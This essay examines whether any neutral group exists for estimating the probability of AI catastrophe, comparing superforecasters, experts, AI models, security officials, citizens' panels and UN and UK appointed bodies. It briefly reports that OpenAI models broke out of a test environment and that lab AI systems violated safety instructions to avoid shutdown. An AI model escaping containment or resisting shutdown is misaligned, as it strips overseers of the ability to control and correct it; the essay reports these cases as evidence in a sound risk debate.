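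Defenders of superforecasters can fairly reply that nobody else has a better record. The experts did no better on the 38 questions and have had no more practice at predicting extinctions. If short-range accuracy is irrelevant, an outsider has one less reason to trust superforecasters, but that doesn't make anyone else more trustworthy.

One participant's account also casts some doubt on how good the 2022 forecasters were. He wrote afterwards that the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one, that only about a third of his group joined in the discussion, and that one member thought humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. This is one person's account of one group. The sceptics of 2023, who spent a median of 80 hours on the work, are harder to dismiss, and their estimate was even lower.

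### Base rates as a starting opinion

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and good forecasters usually start from one. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance to every dramatic change that might happen within a year, another gives 15%, and 5% of the changes happen. The first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.0475 and the second's is 0.0575, where lower is better. Over enough questions, the first will look clearly more skilled, and only the first may be named a superforecaster.

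The first forecaster is better at those questions and deserves the title. But a contest like this also selects for people who expect things to stay roughly as they are, and such people will tend to think that AI won't end civilisation. Superforecasters are therefore not a neutral pool on this question, even though no one chose them for their views on AI.

Their defenders can say that forecasters learned this habit from being right. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and anyone who gave those predictions a low chance did well. That record is useful for judging alarming arguments in general, and it would be odd to disqualify a forecaster for having noticed it.

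It is hard to decide which past cases are similar enough to AI to provide a base rate. The concerned participants in 2023 used a base rate too. Extinction looks very unlikely if AI is compared with earlier technologies that frightened people, but the arrival of a more capable species has often gone badly for the species already there. Forecasting contests give people plenty of practice at choosing comparisons for elections, where they can learn from hundreds of earlier ones, but no practice at choosing them for the arrival of something more intelligent than humans.

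Superforecasters do revise their views when the facts change. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as the experts did. The most common view among them shifted from AI most likely ranking as the technology of a decade to it ranking as the technology of a century.

Whether that is good enough depends on whether a catastrophe would come with warnings. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, so if AI causes smaller disasters first, people like them should become more worried early enough for their forecasts to be useful. The panellists disagreed about this, and some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. But if the catastrophe itself is the first clear evidence, forecasters who wait for evidence will give low estimates until it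 is too late to correct them. Now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment, the institute could go back to the 22 people from 2023 and ask whether the sceptics have changed their estimates as they said they would.

### AI models as forecasters

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, and in September the institute began publishing forecasts of catastrophe from four leading models. The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The panel's experts had given 2% and 5%.

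A model doesn't choose a career, so worry can't have drawn it into a field. But its training text was written by people, and if Sempere is right, worried people have put far more work into their side of the argument than sceptics have into theirs. That text also includes many of the published surveys, so a model's estimate may partly repeat the figures it is supposed to check. A model's forecasting record, like a superforecaster's, is on short-range questions. The models' estimates also differed from one another. For 2050, the estimate from Anthropic's Opus 5 was 1.5% and the estimate from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 7.5%.

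## Whether a neutral pool can exist, and what to do without one

No group so far has been a neutral pool, and there is an argument that no group would be. Judging the risk takes long study, and few people study it for long unless they already have a view. Those who study it for another reason, such as their job, usually benefit from a particular answer. Anyone who knows enough to judge the risk would therefore have either a prior opinion or a stake in the answer.

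### Testing the argument

The claim about long study has limited support. Weeks of study hardly changed the sceptics' estimates in 2023, and conference authors who had barely thought about the question gave the same median as everyone else. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches more credible than anyone else's. If they are right, a random group of people would do as well as a panel of experts, so a neutral pool would be easy to find but not worth consulting. A neutral pool is useful only if study improves people's estimates, and in that case its members have to study the question first.

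Study probably helps with some parts of the question more than others. It may take years to learn to judge whether a method for controlling today's AI systems would work on much stronger ones. But a historian or a retired minister could judge whether governments would act on an early disaster at least as well as a machine learning researcher could, because that is a question about politics.

Few people without a prior view on AI risk study it, because few of them have had a reason to. Most of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 had not sought the subject out, but they engaged with the arguments when someone presented them, though only for an hour. A civil servant or an insurance analyst may spend a year on AI risk because a manager wanted a report. A pool can also be neutral even if everyone in it starts with an opinion, as long as those opinions didn't affect who got in.

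Most people who encounter the subject through work have a stake in the answer, because their employer would prefer some conclusions to others. But someone could pay people a fixed fee whatever they concluded. (Everyone has a stake in not being killed, which may make us all prone to wishful thinking, but that gives no reason to trust one group over another.) The argument therefore explains why no neutral pool has formed by itself, but leaves open whether someone could assemble one.

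A neutrally selected pool might still favour one side when weighing the evidence. Courts draw jurors by lot, but they also restrict the evidence jurors hear because randomly chosen people can be misled. Conversely, a woman who became a cancer specialist because her mother died of cancer can still read a scan accurately. Organisers can check whether selection was neutral by recording people's opinions before they join, but they could check judgement only by comparing it with outcomes, which don't exist for AI catastrophe.

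### Scientists from other fields

Geologists and epidemiologists mostly chose their careers for reasons unrelated to AI, and few of them would gain or lose much if the risk turned out to be high. They know little about AI at first, but they are used to judging evidence.

They may have little evidence to apply their skill to, because there have been no small AI takeovers from which to extrapolate to a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe asteroid impact as an exception among extinction risks, because scientists can calculate the risk. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

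Selection effects also arise when scientists decide whether to take part. A geologist who agrees to spend months on AI risk probably finds the idea more plausible than a colleague who declines. Organisers may also prefer scientists who already know something about AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI includes a physics professor, but she uses AI models in her work on radiation in space.

### National security professionals

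People who work in defence and intelligence judge uncertain threats for a living, and most chose that work before AI was a major part of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Forty percent gave at least a 5% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people.

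The median was therefore below 5% for an event far smaller than the loss of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. But a third of respondents expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. The same group can look fairly calm or very alarmed, depending on which outcome counts as a catastrophe.

The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), led with another figure. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Someone who estimates the risk at 1% and would accept 0.5% belongs to that 61%, so the figure depends on how much risk respondents would accept as well as how much they expect.

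These respondents are not a neutral pool. Ninety-three percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and a security official who thinks AI is overhyped is less likely to have done so. Some will have done so because they were told to, which would weaken the selection. The survey's support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, may have put some sceptics off. Respondents may also have had professional reasons to lean towards alarm or optimism, since either a frightening threat or a promising new tool can justify a bigger budget.

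The respondents' knowledge is also less independent than it looks. They complained that policymakers depend on "industry voices" and have no capacity of their own to evaluate AI. If that was true of the respondents themselves, their estimates partly repeat what AI developers told them.

A military staff college could get much closer to neutral entry by assigning a whole class of officers to study AI risk for a term and then surveying all of them, because the officers would have chosen to join the army but not to study the topic.

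### Randomly chosen citizens

A citizens' panel starts with a random draw, often of households. Most people invited decline, so those who accept may be unusually interested in the subject. Organisers can correct for this by using an ordinary poll to measure how worried the public is about AI, then choosing volunteers whose worries match the poll. Climate Assembly UK similarly used concern about climate change as one of its criteria for choosing members in 2020. Organisers of expert surveys can't make this correction, because they would need to know what well-informed people in general think.

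Panel members may be drawn fairly, but someone still has to choose the speakers and the reading. In the AI Impacts poll of Americans, the same arguments for risk raised or lowered estimates depending on whether counterarguments came with them. Organisers could measure the speakers' influence by running several panels with different speakers. Final estimates of 2%, 3% and 4% from three panels would mean the choice of speakers mattered little, while 1%, 10% and 40% would mean the estimates mostly reflected who spoke.

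Citizens also have only a few weekends to learn the subject, and small probabilities are hard to handle without practice. Even experienced officials use them strangely. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. A citizens' panel is better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on what people value. A random sample of the public has a better claim to make that decision than any group of experts.

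### Two appointed bodies

Governments have set up two international bodies to assess the evidence on AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit on AI safety that the UK hosted in November 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning, to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). He had already made his concern public by signing both of the well-known 2023 open letters about AI's dangers. An advisory panel comments on the content, but the chair has ultimate responsibility for it, TechRound reported.

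Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate one member of the advisory panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* listed 31 names and two vacancies in July 2025. More than a dozen of the 31 worked for ministries or government agencies. The United States nominated a lawyer from its Department of Commerce, and Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer. According to the government's summary of the report's principles, members can record dissenting views, but the summary doesn't mention conflicts of interest.

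The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more formal. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The Assembly restricted the panel to non-military AI, so its work excludes military uses of AI that could cause mass death.

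Candidates applied on their own behalf for a post that the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described as unpaid. More than 2,600 people applied. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because it saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

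Bengio co-chairs this body too, with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Most members are academics. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other members include a philosopher, an expert on children's rights and a physician who became chief AI officer of a health organisation.

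The panel had not published its members' individual declarations when it released its first report in July. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. An investigation by the journalist Nafeez Ahmed, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (September 2026), found that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

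### Selection by nominators

Nomination doesn't remove selection, because people still choose whether to apply and the nominators then add their own preferences. The UN's reviewers had so many applicants that they could have produced almost any range of opinion. Even if only one applicant in 50 had held some unusual view about catastrophe, that would have been 52 people, more than enough to fill the 40-member panel. There is no sign that the reviewers selected for opinion, but the published criteria of expertise, discipline, region and gender wouldn't have prevented it.

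The conflict-of-interest rules would not help either, because they cover what members stand to gain and not what they believe. A candidate who has said publicly that AI will kill everyone, or that the idea is nonsense, does not have to declare that as a conflict. A quota for opinions would fail, like the balanced panel, because nobody knows what proportions to aim for.

Tucker and colleagues suspect that the UN panel's membership affected the content of its report. They say the report gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and so mirrors the research of some prominent members. They don't question anyone's integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. The critics work on responsible AI and its social effects, so their own view of the right priorities isn't neutral either.

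The nominators have interests too. A government that wants an AI industry might prefer experts who think the risk is small, and one that is far behind in AI might prefer experts who recommend that everyone slow down. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominations to the UN panel, and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government. This would avoid some obvious conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude most of the people who have seen the strongest models before release. The panel would then consist largely of academics, who have their own reasons to sound sceptical.

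Committees also tend to agree on sentences that everyone can accept. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability. A member who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 30% could both sign that. The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and says it doesn't expect any member to endorse every point, so an outsider can't tell how far apart the members are.

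The two bodies also overlap too much to count as independent sources. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras sits on both, and the UN official who coordinates the scientific panel's secretariat is on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

A simple change would make appointed bodies much more informative. Each member could estimate the probability of catastrophe, using a fixed definition, before the first meeting and again a year later. The secretariat could publish both sets of estimates without names. Readers would then know what views of the risk the nominators had selected, and whether a year of study had changed them.

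### Separate groups, new weights and bounds

If no group is neutral, analysts can try to correct the figures they have. The easiest step is to report each group separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, which requires only that people state their occupation. Organisers then can't change the headline figure by inviting more of one group. But readers still don't know which group to believe, and any selection effects within a group still affect its figure.

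Reweighting tries to remove that selection by counting some people more than others. Imagine a field of 100 safety researchers. Eighty were already worried as students and now put the risk at 25% on average, while the other 20 weren't worried and now put it at 10%. The plain average is 22%. Suppose one in 25 worried students joined the field, and one in 100 unworried students. Each researcher in the first group then stands for 25 students, and each in the second for 100, so the two groups get equal weight and the average falls to 17.5%. If one in ten worried students joined instead, and the unworried rate stayed the same, the average would fall to about 14%. The right weights depend on the rates at which worried and unworried students joined, which nobody has recorded. The study proposed earlier would measure these rates by following students from the start.

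Survey researchers usually reweight responses by traits they can observe. AI Impacts knows, for instance, that researchers in industry answered less often than others, so it could count each of their answers more heavily. But suppose that in both industry and universities, 20% of researchers are concerned, and they are twice as likely to answer as the rest. Then 33% of respondents in each group would be concerned, and weighting by employer would leave the overall estimate at 33%.

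Bounding is a more modest approach, in which the analyst states how strong the selection could be and reports every answer consistent with that. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were between half and three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share is between 32% and 73%. This method is honest about the uncertainty, but a critic who thinks they were five times as likely to answer will reject the lower bound, and the survey contains no data that could settle the disagreement.

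Neutral opinion could lie outside the range between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned participants' 20%. Those figures would be bounds if everyone with an informed opinion belonged to a group whose median was in that range, but informed people who belong to no such group could have a median outside it.

### Weighting experts by accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to weight experts without regard to their opinions on the main question. Each expert first answers test questions to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the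 high figure.

A statistical test then scores how well the results fit that pattern. A perfect fit scores 1. An overconfident expert, with five answers in each of the four ranges, scores about 0.00014. Cooke's method multiplies this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. A few experts often end up with most of the weight, and their reasons for joining the field don't matter if they keep being right.

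Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions works when those questions require the same skill as the main question. Volcanologists can test each other on past eruptions. For AI catastrophe, the nearest substitutes are questions about AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so weighting by accuracy would have changed the median estimate mostly by luck.

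Scoring rules can also bias forecasts. Log loss penalizes underestimates of rare events far more than overestimates, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with only a vague idea of a small risk should report the high end of the range. They also suspect that forecasters lean towards worry because the forecasting hobby overlaps with effective altruism. That is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' very low estimates, but it shows that people disagree even about the direction in which selection biases forecasters.

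### Paying researchers to study the question

An organiser who can't correct for selection could try to avoid it. A funder could draw 200 names at random from a list of conference authors and pay each person for three months of full-time study. That would give each participant about 500 hours, six times as long as the sceptics of 2023 spent. At $60,000 each, the study would cost $12 million, or about 8% of what Asya Bergal's team alone gave away in 2025. If the group's average corresponded to 3%, the margin of error would run from about 2.5% to 3.7%, given the spread of opinion in the threshold model.

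The design depends on most people accepting the fellowship. If only a fifth accept, they may be the people who find the subject interesting, in which case the design would have the same selection problem as an ordinary survey and cost more. The organisers could reduce this problem by asking everyone for a risk estimate before mentioning the fellowship, then checking whether those who accepted were already more worried than those who refused.

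A random sample of conference authors would represent only conference authors, most of whom had chosen to build AI. The funder could also draw groups of equal size from other lists, such as those of statisticians, historians and army officers. If the groups' views started far apart and ended close together, it would be hard to attribute their final views to selection. But the reading list might have led them all to the same wrong answer, so two teams with opposing views should compile it together.

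Published estimates would also make a pool less neutral. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the 2022 tournament's medians now serve as an anchor, which later forecasters may adjust only slightly. Participants who all knew the same numbers could agree without having learned much. Funding could also bias answers, because a participant who hopes for another grant might give the answer they think the donor wants. Splitting the cost between an AI company and a safety charity would at least leave participants unsure which answer would please their funders.

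### Judging arguments instead of counting heads

All these methods are meant to improve a count of opinions. An outsider could instead ignore the count and judge the arguments, since an argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it or why they joined the field. This is the only remedy that doesn't require knowing how selection worked.

Someone still has to judge the arguments, and a novice who asks experts to check the technical premises is relying on selected people again. Breaking the case into smaller claims helps. For example, the UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. An outsider can ask a statistician whether the experiments support that claim, without asking anyone how likely extinction is. It is harder to find a neutral specialist to judge whether a model's behaviour in a test predicts the behaviour of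 much stronger systems in the world, and most of the disagreement is about that inference.

Selection also affects which arguments get developed. If Sempere is right that the case for risk has had far more work than the case against, even a fair judge will be comparing a well-developed case with a hasty one. A funder could pay able sceptics to spend two years on the best case for low risk, and pay safety researchers to answer it in writing. The sceptics would be a heavily selected group, but that wouldn't matter because the exercise wouldn't treat the number of people on each side as evidence.

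### Probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should stop using these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, but none are similar enough to extinction caused by AI. titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that a trend drawn from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but it would describe today's systems instead of the ones people fear. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as with asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on personal judgement, but that would need a track record that can't exist.

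Their objection is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that someone who loses a business shouldn't have to accept "some experts said 10%" as one. Restrictions on releasing open AI models, for instance, would place definite burdens on particular people to guard against a speculative danger. They also fear that if extinction is bad enough, even a 1% guess can seem to justify stopping AI development, so a great deal depends on whether the guess should have been 0.01%.

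For the same reason, they put the burden of proof on one side. They list ways in which estimates could be too high and deliberately leave out ways they could be too low, because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions. This makes sense as a rule for when a state may coerce its citizens, but it would bias an attempt to find out how large the risk is.

AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because when they decide to rush a technology or regulate it carefully, they are already assuming something about the size of its benefits and harms. It considers the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

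A simple calculation shows what level of risk a decision implies. Suppose a precaution costs $500 billion and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would do $1,000 trillion of damage. The precaution is worth the money if the risk is above 0.5%. A government that accepts those figures and rejects the precaution as too expensive is acting as though the risk is lower than that, whether or not anyone in the cabinet has given a number.

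Which group the government asks affects its decision only when the threshold falls between the two groups' estimates. At a threshold of 0.5%, the sceptics of 2023 would reject the precaution and the concerned participants would buy it. If the same precaution cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 0.05% and both groups would buy it. If it cost $500 trillion, neither would.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that governments should then also check that their policies are good if the risk is high. The same reader noticed that their essay calls restrictions on AI development "likely to increase" existential risk. This claim is also a judgement about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and it has no more support from past cases or theory than the estimates they reject.

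Another reader pointed out that a minister needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but even a perfectly neutral pool's forecasts of catastrophe would already include guesses about what governments will do. Two forecasters may both say 5%, one because she thinks AI isn't very dangerous and the other because he thinks it is extremely dangerous but expects governments to act in time. If ministers took the second forecast as a reason to relax, the risk would rise above 5%.
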